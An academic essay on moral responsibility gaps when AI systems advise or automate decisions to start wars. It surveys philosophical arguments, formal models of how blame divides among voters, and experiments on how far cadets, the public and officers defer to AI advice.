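Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has concentrated on culpability, or blame for wrongdoing, and neglected three other kinds of responsibility. In their example of a culpability gap, a partly automated car crashes. Its behaviour depended on the driver, the manufacturer, several software firms, data from other drivers and the agencies that set the standards. The crash was avoidable, but each party may have a legitimate excuse because none could have predicted or prevented it alone.

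A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program, for example, may be unable to tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis. That is a loss to the patient even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

Public accountability is officials' duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. AI can weaken it by moving discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the software some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

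The fourth gap concerns active responsibility, which is forward-looking. It arises when people who design or use AI don't recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. A soldier may know that he must use a new weapon lawfully but have too little training to do so, or be unable to resist pressure from his superiors.

Large bureaucracies produced these gaps before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI creates new versions of this old problem and adds technical opacity.

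### When the system advises and a person signs

A prime minister who signs an order to strike controls that decision in the sense that she could have refused. Sparrow still thinks a version of his problem arises for people who act on information from AI. He describes a fighter pilot whose display shows icons for nearby aircraft, which an AI system has marked as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a marking is wrong and the pilot shoots, but leaves the question open.

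Matthias observes that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do. A cabinet wants a warning system because it can process more data than any minister could, so no minister can check its conclusion by going through the data herself.

But ministers can know how far to trust a system without knowing how it reached its conclusion. In the false-warning case, they could have asked for the system's error rates and learned that most alerts are false if the neighbour rarely prepares an attack. A cabinet that struck without asking would be to blame for its own ignorance, however opaque the software. Opacity is a better excuse when the known error rates no longer apply, for instance because an adversary has planted false data that nobody could reasonably have detected.

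Moral accountability is harder to preserve. If a bereaved family asked the prime minister why she thought an attack was imminent, she could say that she trusted the system and explain why, but she might be unable to say what the neighbour had done to make an attack seem likely. A legislature would have the same difficulty getting an answer, and official secrecy and the supplier's interest in keeping its methods confidential would make it worse. Governments have long gone to war on secret intelligence, so this gap in public accountability already exists, but AI would widen it.

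Advice also passes through many people between the supplier's software and the cabinet. This is the problem of many hands, and because of it each person may plausibly claim to have done her own part properly. It can also open a gap in active responsibility well before any war, if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked the error rates.

Researchers disagree about whether many hands can produce a true responsibility gap. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), says they cannot, because the group as a whole is still responsible even when it would be unfair to pass its responsibility on to the members. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count many hands among the causes of culpability gaps. Both views could be right about the individuals. Whether anyone remains to blame depends on whether a cabinet or a state can itself bear blame. Erskine says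 it can, but others disagree.

### Blame for relying on the system

Oimann traces part of the dispute over autonomous weapons to two comparisons. People who liken the weapons to tools regard the weapons' actions as delayed human decisions and see no gap in responsibility, while people who liken them to soldiers with some discretion tend to see one. The choice of comparison matters less when an AI system only advises, because the cabinet still decides whether to strike, whether its advice comes from an instrument or a human intelligence chief.

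The philosopher Seumas Miller (not the Miller who writes with Erskine) thinks there is no moral gap even for weapons. If leaders use a system that they know, or should know, is unpredictable and could cause great loss of life, they are responsible for the unjust harm that results. They cannot plead ignorance of what it would do, because they knew it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note published in April, Miller (2025) says without qualification that there is no gap. In a journal article that October, Miller (2025) says there is "arguably" no moral gap.

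Miller's argument closes many supposed gaps in responsibility, but not all of them. Every adviser, human or AI, is somewhat unpredictable, and a leader is to blame for the bad result of a known risk only if the risk was unreasonable. Miller says that unpredictability can be acceptable under restricted conditions, such as when operators stop a weapon from learning during a mission, its explosive charge is small and civilians have long since left the area. If a weapon used within such limits still kills unjustly, his argument gives no clear ground for blame.

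Oimann has a different objection to closing the gap by holding developers responsible. She argues that a manufacturer's responsibility for making a weapon safe does not replace an operator's responsibility for using it, so blaming the manufacturer leaves open whether anyone is to blame for the use. She is right that these are separate duties, but people can be to blame for a harm because of an earlier fault, as when a drunk driver kills someone after he can no longer control the car. Ministers who recklessly adopt a warning system are in a similar position when it misleads them.

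Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among its members. Decisions to start a war are simpler in one respect, because ministers at the top of the chain have nobody above them to pass responsibility to.

### Accidents without blame

Simpson and Müller defend the opposite reply to Sparrow, that nobody may be to blame and that this can be acceptable. They reason from how engineers allocate responsibility for a bridge. Engineers must build it to withstand specified loads and weather, inspectors must check it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years washes it away, perhaps nobody is, because the money to prevent that would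 have done more good elsewhere.

They call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. To meet it, they say, autonomous weapons must expose civilians on the other side to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Similarly, a dam that might burst can still benefit the villagers below it if they would otherwise face a greater danger from floods. If a weapon meets the tolerance level and still kills a civilian, no one is necessarily to blame, though someone may owe compensation.

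For warning systems, the first condition would require AI to make mistaken wars less likely, not just to raise fewer false alarms. Suppose that human analysts alone would raise 80 false alarms over some long period, and that the cabinet would strike a neighbouring country on one in 80 of them. Suppose also that an AI system would raise only 50, but that ministers would trust it more and strike on one in 25. The neighbour would then suffer two unjust strikes instead of one. So nobody can set a tolerance level for the software without studying how leaders respond to it.

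Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but find this defence close to circular. The comparison with bridges assumes that someone can set reasonable standards of care for AI, which is part of what is in dispute. Bridge builders have seen many bridges fail, but there have been far fewer wars, and there is no public record of how often AI advice has caused one.

Simpson and Müller also allow for strict tolerance levels, which require absolute reliability because failure would be too serious. If morality sets such a level, someone without an excuse is to blame for every failure. A system that can start a war by itself is a good candidate for a strict level, especially if the war could become nuclear.

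Peter Königs has questioned why a responsibility gap should trouble us, even if one exists. If everyone took proper care and nobody did wrong, blame seems out of place. One answer is that people take less care when they expect to have an excuse. A government that neglected testing would still be to blame, so this answer is strongest where an inquiry could not tell carelessness from bad luck. Opaque software and secret intelligence make the two hard to tell apart, which is a reason to keep records that would let an inquiry do so.

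### Responsibility by assignment

Patrick Taylor Smith of the US Naval Academy rejects the starting point of all earlier work on the question. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), he argues that in settings this complex, a person is responsible when a fair institution assigns her responsibility, much as institutions settle each person's share of income. He considers direct moral responsibility an unworkable standard because no commander can know or control enough, and other people's choices about training and equipment also shape what she can see and do. Smith recalls computer simulations with no civilians in them, which defence consultants use to compare tactics and which indirectly influence what the armed forces buy.

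To find fair rules, Smith asks what people would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. People who might turn out to be a young lieutenant, an executive or a politician would not accept rules that exempted any of the three. The penalties can differ. A firm might pay compensation and a commander might lose her chance of promotion, while others face prosecution or public censure. Smith expressly includes the civilian leaders who decide where and why to go to war among those responsible.

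His proposal suits compensation and dismissal, which a person can fairly bear under rules she accepted with the job. Some writers similarly propose that officials accept liability in advance. Criminal punishment and censure are harder to justify in this way, because they express the judgment that someone did wrong, and a fair procedure will not make that judgment true if she did not. It is also unclear who should take part in choosing the rules. Smith speaks of balancing the claims of people within the defence system, but in the false-warning case the neighbour's citizens suffer the strike, so a fair choice would have to consider their position too.

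Daniel Tigard doubts that there is a technological responsibility gap. He sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. It includes demanding explanations and trying to change future behaviour. After the false-warning war, a parliament could question ministers, make the intelligence agency explain its procedures and require the supplier to repair the system, all without first settling on a philosophical theory of blame. But the practice can continue after it has stopped working well, for instance when ministers attend every hearing and can say only that they trusted the system. A flexible practice can also lead to blaming a convenient scapegoat, and this risk grows the more the public wants to see someone punished.

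In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz thinks the responsibility gap is still open. She argues that much recent work on "responsible AI" is about designing systems that comply with the law, although lawful conduct is not always ethical. She understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects as human beings. Her criticism is a reason not to treat legal liability as a complete solution, but it does not show that nobody is blameworthy. It better supports the claim that moral accountability is lost than the claim that culpability is lost.

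Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp agree with the sceptics that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms caused by autonomous machines are no one's fault, and that we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real danger is a "control gap", which exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what an acceptable level of risk requires. This idea is useful because it directs attention to the machine before anyone is killed. It fits automated self-defence well but advice less well, because a cabinet can have full control over its decision and still act on a false belief.

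### The false-warning case in two versions

In the original case, the system advises and the cabinet decides. In a second version, the government connects the same system to its missiles, so that every alert launches a strike without a further human decision. The table shows how the premises of the gap argument apply to each version.

| Premise | Cabinet decides | System launches |
|---|---|---|
| Blame requires control and knowledge | Holds | Holds |
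| Makers and users lack them | Fails: ministers could refuse, and could have learned the error rates | True at the moment of launch, false of the decision to connect the system |
| We cannot blame the system | Holds | Holds |
| There is nobody else to blame | Doubtful if the state can bear blame | Doubtful if the state can bear blame |
| Deaths in war call for someone responsible | Holds for answerability, disputed for blame | Holds for answerability, disputed for blame |

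With this system, blame is easy to assign in the automated version, even though that version looks like the better example of a responsibility gap. If each period lasts a week and the weeks are independent, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per period makes the chance of at least one false alarm in a peaceful year 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. Anyone who connected the system knowing its error rate would have made an unprovoked strike very likely within a year.

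A gap would require a far more reliable system and good evidence of its reliability, which would be hard to get. Suppose officials tested a system through 1,000 quiet weeks, about 19 years, without a false alarm. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 false alarms in 1,000 weeks, or roughly a one-in-seven chance of an unprovoked strike each year. Simulated tests could add data, but only about conditions their designers had thought of. Leaders who automate the decision are therefore likely to know, or be in a position to know, that they lack the evidence to justify it.

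When the cabinet decides, a blameless mistake is easier to imagine. Suppose the ministers learn that only 9 of every 59 alerts are correct and ask for independent evidence. The agency produces an intercepted order that is 30 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if none is. The odds of an attack rise from 9:50 to 270:50, a chance of about 84 per cent. If the order turns out to be a forgery that no competent analyst could have detected, the ministers may have a good excuse for believing an attack was coming, but they would still have to explain why an 84 per cent chance was enough to justify a war.

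The calculation also assumes that the system had not already used the intercept. If it had, the cabinet counted the same evidence twice, and the true chance of an attack was lower than it believed. The analysts may not have known which sources the system used, and the ministers may not have thought to ask. Although this mistake is easy to make, it is also easy to prevent, so the analysts, the ministers, or both probably should have caught it.

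## How responsibility divides among many decision-makers

If a cabinet goes to war because it counted the same intercepted message twice, its analysts and ministers can blame one another, and each minister can say that the others would have ordered the strike without her. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought it was hard, even in principle, to say which of the many officials who contribute to a government's decision are morally responsible for it.

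Philip Pettit thinks there can also be a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that both conclusions are premature, because nobody had worked out exactly how each person's conduct connects to the result. That connection is easiest to trace when the conduct is a vote.

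### Votes that change nothing

Suppose the three ministers in the false-warning case vote 3–0 to strike. On a simple test of causation, an act causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. If any one minister had voted no, the strike would still have gone ahead by 2–1, so by this test none of the votes caused it. If people are responsible only for what they cause, no minister is responsible for the war.

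The usual reply is to change the test for causation. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Suppose three ministers vote for a strike and two votes are enough. Minister A's and Minister B's votes are sufficient together but not separately, so each is a necessary part of that pair. The same is true of every other pair, which makes all three votes causes.

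To be responsible, a minister must also have been capable of choosing for herself and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the strike. She need not have been able to prevent it. If she had voted no, the strike would have gone ahead without her help, so she cannot excuse a yes vote by saying that it would have happened anyway.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change before hers decides the result. If three ministers vote 3–0, one other minister must switch, so each has a degree of 1/2. If they vote 2–1, both yes votes are already decisive, so each of those ministers has a degree of 1, and the dissenter has 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an election won 11–0, each voter's degree is 1/6.

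A degree of 1/2 measures only how close a vote came to being decisive. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.5 in a 3–0 vote and to 2 in a 2–1 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they are not probabilities either.

### A war that most ministers oppose

A cabinet may vote on the reasons for a war instead of on the war itself. Suppose the ministers agree that they should fight only if an attack is imminent and no peaceful means remain, and that they answer as follows:

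| | An attack is imminent | No peaceful means remain | Go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The cabinet goes to war if it votes on each reason separately, but stays at peace if it votes on the war itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose the cabinet also asks whether war would do more good than harm, and only A, who had supported the war, says no. The cabinet now answers yes to all three questions by 2–1, even though all three ministers think the war is wrong.

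Pettit uses the dilemma to argue that groups are agents. He also argues that nobody is individually responsible for a result that every member opposed. Braham and van Hees disagree, because B could have stopped the war by answering no on imminence. Pettit discounts that option because the answer would have been insincere, but they think such strategic voting is reasonable. They call the supposed gap in responsibility a "normative void" because it exists only if morality forbids members to vote strategically.

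Strategic voting is a poor remedy in a war cabinet, because the government also needs honest answers about an attack for other decisions, such as whether to evacuate border towns. But B could see where the votes were leading, and she could have objected honestly by demanding a vote on the war itself. If she stayed silent, that is a reason to blame her. She has a good excuse if nobody had told her that the cabinet would combine the answers, and in that case whoever designed the procedure has more to explain.

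On Chockler and Halpern's measure, there is no responsibility gap here. Every yes answer was decisive, so B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a war they opposed. A, who wanted the war in the two-question version, has the same degree.

### When an AI system answers one of the questions

Now suppose the cabinet accepts the AI system's alert as settling whether a threat is imminent and votes only on whether peaceful means remain. A and C say none remain, B disagrees, and the cabinet goes to war on a 2–1 vote.

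The outcome is the same as before, but B's degree of responsibility has fallen from 1 to 0, because she voted no in the only vote. C is still decisive, though her doubts about the attack no longer count. When the ministers voted on imminence, either A or B could have prevented the war by changing her mind about the alert. Now the war would go ahead even if all three thought the alert was false, as long as two of them thought no peaceful means remained. The cabinet no longer checks the claim that provides the just cause, even though most alerts may be false.

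No minister voted on whether the threat was imminent, so responsibility for that judgement depends on who decided to let the alert settle the question. If the ministers did, those who agreed are responsible for that decision. Officials might instead have presented the alert as established fact, in which case the ministers may not have realised there was anything to vote on.

Much the same can happen when the ministers vote on everything. If all three follow the alert, they accept by 3–0 that an attack is imminent. The vote then reflects only the system's judgment, even though it looks like three people agreeing. A different output from the system would have changed every vote, so on Chockler and Halpern's measure the alert has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the cabinet's answer, and each minister's vote has 1/2. A broken sensor could also have a degree of 1, so the number is no reason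 to blame the system.

### Voting in turn

Several 2025 papers use a stricter definition of responsibility. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call someone counterfactually responsible for an outcome if she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They base this on Harry Frankfurt's statement of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A procedure has a responsibility gap if a bad outcome can occur for which nobody is responsible in this sense, and it has diffusion if two or more people can be responsible at once.

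By this definition, a secret ballot that approves a strike always leaves a responsibility gap, even when the vote is 2–1. No minister can guarantee that the strike will be rejected, because the other two could outvote her.

Having people act in turn, each knowing what the others have already done, can help prevent failures for which no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that needs a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose independently and arrive in three different colours, and none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the two men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for any failure.

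Turn-taking helps a cabinet less. Suppose A, B and C vote aloud in that order. The strike can pass in four ways:

| Votes of A, B and C | Who could have guaranteed no strike |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody |
| Yes, no, yes | C |
| No, yes, yes | B and C |

When ministers A and B both vote for war, they decide the matter before C votes. But neither could have guaranteed peace by voting no, because the other two ministers could still have formed a majority for war.

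This definition seems too strict as a test for blame. Jiang and Naumov write that in many US states, a death-row prisoner receives clemency only if both the state board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible, because neither could have saved him alone. Yet either refusal was enough to ensure his death. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that both would be responsible under another conception of responsibility.

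In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov ask who could have prevented the gap itself. In the 3–0 vote, A could have voted no, which would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible for any strike that followed. After A voted yes, B could have done the same by voting no and leaving the decision to C. A and B therefore have second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible in the ordinary way. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once in a fixed sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

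Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the programme chair assigned no reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible for the missing review. In the false-warning case, an official who failed to assign someone to check the alert would be in a similar position.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". Such a procedure always reaches a point, whatever people do, where one participant alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a turn-taking procedure without diffusion of responsibility must also be an elected dictatorship, and that if it has only two participants, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

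The US legislative process shows that responsibility can still be spread among decision-makers in an elected dictatorship. If Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto.

In these results, someone must be responsible for a refusal to act, just as for an action. A state that worries mainly about wrongful wars can therefore do better than the results suggest by requiring unanimity. Each of the three ministers can then prevent a strike, so all three are responsible if there is one. The responsibility gap moves to cases in which the cabinet wrongly fails to act, because no minister could have secured a strike alone. Naumov and Tao describe a similar arrangement in ten of the thirteen American colonies, where the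 assembly, the governor and the king could each block a law but none could enact one alone.

Requiring unanimity diffuses responsibility. Naumov and Tao think this is generally undesirable because people may wait for others to act, or blame one another in a circle. Still, if a government starts a wrongful war, it is better that three people could have stopped it than that nobody could.

A table is enough to check three ministers' choices for responsibility gaps, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional person who makes a yes-or-no choice, and twenty people have over a million. Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method exists for checking for gaps or diffusion, so people may not notice a gap in a long chain of analysts, officials and ministers until something goes wrong.

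### Clear blame and one-person rule

Cabinets usually have more than two options. Suppose the ministers choose between a strike, a naval blockade and talks. Each option gets one vote, and the prime minister, who voted for the strike, breaks the tie in its favor. The minister who voted for a blockade could have voted for talks, so she is responsible for the use of force, but she is not responsible for the rejection of a blockade. The minister who voted for talks is responsible for the rejection of a blockade but not for the use of force. The prime minister is responsible for both.

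This case adapts Braham and van Hees's example of a hiring committee. When people are responsible for different features of the same outcome, they call the result fragmentation. They prove that any procedure that never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator, someone who can impose any outcome whatever the others do.

Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
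- Only individuals bear responsibility, and their formal roles make no difference to it.
- Everyone is capable of autonomous choice, knows the relevant facts about the decision, and has only reasonable alternatives.
- Any grouping of outcomes can be a morally relevant feature, though the proof does not need all of them.

How responsibility divides depends heavily on the number of possible outcomes. If the only options are to strike or not, decision-makers can be responsible for just one feature of a strike, so responsibility cannot fragment. An ordinary majority vote can then avoid both gaps and fragmentation.

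When there are more options, giving one person the power to start wars would make it easier to know whom to blame, but that is a weak reason to do it. A country struck by mistake gains little from knowing exactly who ordered the strike. Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it loses the knowledge and representation that wider participation brings. They would rather accept fragmented responsibility than gaps in it.

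How clearly responsibility falls on a single leader also depends on whether she knows the relevant facts. If a president with sole authority relies on an AI system and its analysts for those facts, the people who shaped the information could share the blame for her decision, even though they had no authority to make it.

One drawback of fragmentation is that people can be held responsible for outcomes they opposed. Braham and van Hees hold Ralph Nader's voters in Florida responsible for George W. Bush's victory in the 2000 US presidential election, because votes for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Most of those voters were far from Bush politically. Similarly, a minister might hold out for talks even though she knows only a blockade can win enough votes to defeat a strike. On their account, she is responsible for the strike, although she wanted it least.

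### Whether sharing blame reduces it

People often treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Michael Barnett, a scholar of international relations, complains of "democratizing blame" in world politics, where guilty parties list everyone else involved until their own culpability is "a meaningless fraction". If blame is divided this way, each member of a three-person cabinet bears a third of the blame for a war, and each member of a 500-seat legislature that unanimously approved one bears a five-hundredth.

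Derek Parfit argued against dividing credit for a joint result into shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If each counts a quarter of the result as her own, each saves 25 lives. Suppose that one of the four could instead save ten other people who would otherwise die, and that a fifth person would take her place on the platform. If she leaves, the miners are still saved and the ten others live too. But counting shares implies that she should stay, because 25 is more than ten.

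In another case, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference made by a single press, but the presses together cause agony. Parfit holds that every torturer acts wrongly, because each knows that his act belongs to a set of acts that together inflict great suffering.

These cases concern which acts are wrong, so someone could accept Parfit's judgments and still think a wrongdoer in a large group deserves less blame. The best reason to doubt this is that blame works differently from debt. If the ministers jointly owe the neighbour compensation and one of them pays it all, the neighbour has no further claim on the others. But if an inquiry finds that A ignored the system's error rates, and later finds that B did too, the second finding is no reason to think better of A.

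When many people share a decision, some of them often have excuses that do reduce their blame. A legislator who votes after reading a two-page summary may be less to blame than a minister who attended every briefing, because the legislator knew less and had less influence. This excuse doesn't depend on how many people share the decision, since she would have it even if she were the only legislator.

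Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility shrink as majorities grow, which makes them a bad guide to how much blame someone deserves. Two ministers who have carried a vote for war by 2–1 could halve their degrees of responsibility by persuading the third to join them. But drawing another person into a wrongful war should, if anything, make the two ministers more blameworthy.

Dividing blame causes a further problem when people count an AI system among those who share it. If three ministers and the system each took a quarter of the blame, the system's quarter would fall on nobody, since the system cannot bear blame. The division would create a responsibility gap even if each minister was fully to blame.

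### Knowledge, role and intention

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, based on what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. His degree of responsibility for the death is 1, and the others' is 0. But each marksman had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each one's degree of blame is 1/10.

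By this measure, a minister in the false-warning case who votes for the strike, certain that the other two will too, has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the strike. If she knows that only 9 of every 59 alerts are correct, she puts the chance that the strike is unprovoked at 50/59, and her degree of blame for an unprovoked strike is half of that, about 0.42. If she instead mistakes the system's 90 per cent detection rate for the chance that an attack is coming, she puts the chance that the strike is unprovoked at only 10 per cent, and her degree of blame falls to 0.05.

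Ignorance should not excuse her so easily if she could have asked. Chockler and Halpern note that the law may consider what someone should have known instead of what she did know. By that standard, her degree of blame returns to 0.42. But their formula cannot determine what she should have known, which depends on her role. A defence minister who was responsible for testing the system has less excuse than an agriculture minister, even though their votes count equally.

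An intelligence chief has no vote, and a model of the cabinet includes her only if the modeller decides to add her. Braham and van Hees discuss a case in which someone breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plant and it dies. The Queen of England did not water it either, but the modeller left her out, which is obviously right. It is harder to decide whether a model of the false-warning case should include the engineers who set the alert threshold. Leaving them out would clear them of responsibility before anyone had examined what they did.

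Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and possible alternatives from their measures of responsibility and blame. They say President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted reprehensibly requires considering what else he could have done. His decision concerned how to fight a war, but the same point applies to starting one. Two ministers might vote for the same strike on the same evidence, one because she fears an attack and the other because she wants the neighbour's territory and welcomes the alert as a pretext. Their degrees of responsibility and blame would be the same, although the minister who wants the territory would have acted far worse.

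## Experiments on AI advice and the sense of responsibility

A minister who votes for a strike because an AI system has raised an alert may feel that the decision was not fully hers. If that feeling is common, it matters before a war as well as after it, because people who feel less responsible for a decision may take less care over it. Several writers predict that AI will have this effect on leaders. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on students, online volunteers and military officers, using tasks from the conduct of war or from civilian work. None of these experiments asked a head of government or a cabinet to decide whether to start a war.

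### The moral buffer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, as the cabinet does in the false-warning case. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A government that stopped watching its border because it had a warning system would risk this second kind of error.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

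The engineer Mary Cummings thinks automation can also weaken people's sense of responsibility for what happens, because they tend to regard an automated system as an agent with a will of its own. She calls this effect a "moral buffer", since it lets people keep an ethical distance from their actions.

Erskine applies this idea to war, where she expects misplaced responsibility. People might think that the machine has taken over all their responsibility, or that they share it with the machine and so have less themselves. One of her examples, taken from the conduct of war, is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret. It can find and track targets by itself, but in its current form it fires only after an operator enters a password and gives a command. An operator who accepts every target the turret selects may come to see himself as following instructions, although he still decides whether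 it fires.

Erskine expects the same in decisions to start a war, and sees no reason to think that states and international organisations would be less susceptible than individuals. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders who mistake an AI system for a responsible agent could feel "off the moral hook".

Erskine supports this psychological prediction with argument and Cummings's work, not with an experiment on leaders. To test it, researchers need to measure separately whether people follow a machine's advice, how responsible they feel, and how much others blame them, because a minister could follow an alert and still feel fully responsible for the war. Erskine predicts that people will feel relieved of duties they still have, so a drop in felt responsibility supports her only if the person's real control over the decision has not also dropped.

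### Whether people follow the advice

Kahn and her co-authors tested deference with a task from the conduct of war. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds to check three features, such as the shape of the tail. A human analyst or an AI system then usually gave an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

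Kahn and colleagues compared their participants with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. This comparison group had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024.

The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did:

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
| After advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
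| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither group's responses to AI and to a human analyst differed significantly. This null result is important for Erskine's prediction because, if ministers would defer just as readily to a confident intelligence chief, the problem is deference to advisers in general and AI has not made it worse. In the full sample of 9,000, however, Horowitz and Kahn did find significant differences between the kinds of adviser, so a small effect may have gone undetected in the smaller sample.

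Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

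They also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion equally often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The comparison covers 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which each group would have received AI advice. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

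Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training in AI, makes cadets better judges of when to rely on a system. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widely available in between. Something about the cadets made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it could be their selection, their general training or their confidence in their own answers.

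Horowitz and Kahn had found a more complicated relation between knowledge and reliance in their larger sample. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most likely to overrate their understanding. The later analysis tested only whether reliance rose or fell steadily with knowledge, so it could have missed this pattern. If the pattern is real, a short briefing on AI might make a minister rely on it more without making her better at spotting its errors.

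Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label as a sign of well-judged trust, since people should rely more on a system that has passed more tests. In the experiment, though, the label did not indicate whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not check the claim of testing. Ministers will often be unable to check such claims, which may come from the supplier or from the officials who bought the system.

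Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that applies to warning systems, ministers may be least likely to question a false alarm from a system that has been right for years.

People may also defer to machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, reviews earlier laboratory experiments. In one, people who worked with an industrial robot became more willing to break a moral rule for the sake of a greater good. In another, people obeyed robots in a position of authority about as much as they obeyed human authorities. Most of this research used short encounters and dilemmas with only two options, but a government facing a threat usually has more, such as negotiating,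 waiting or putting its forces on alert.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a military technology that used AI and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including what the technology was for, how precise it was, who regulated it and how many civilians died. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

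Civilian casualties had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision. International regulation raised it by 0.09 over no regulation, and American regulation had about the same effect. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a human. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether allies or adversaries also used it.

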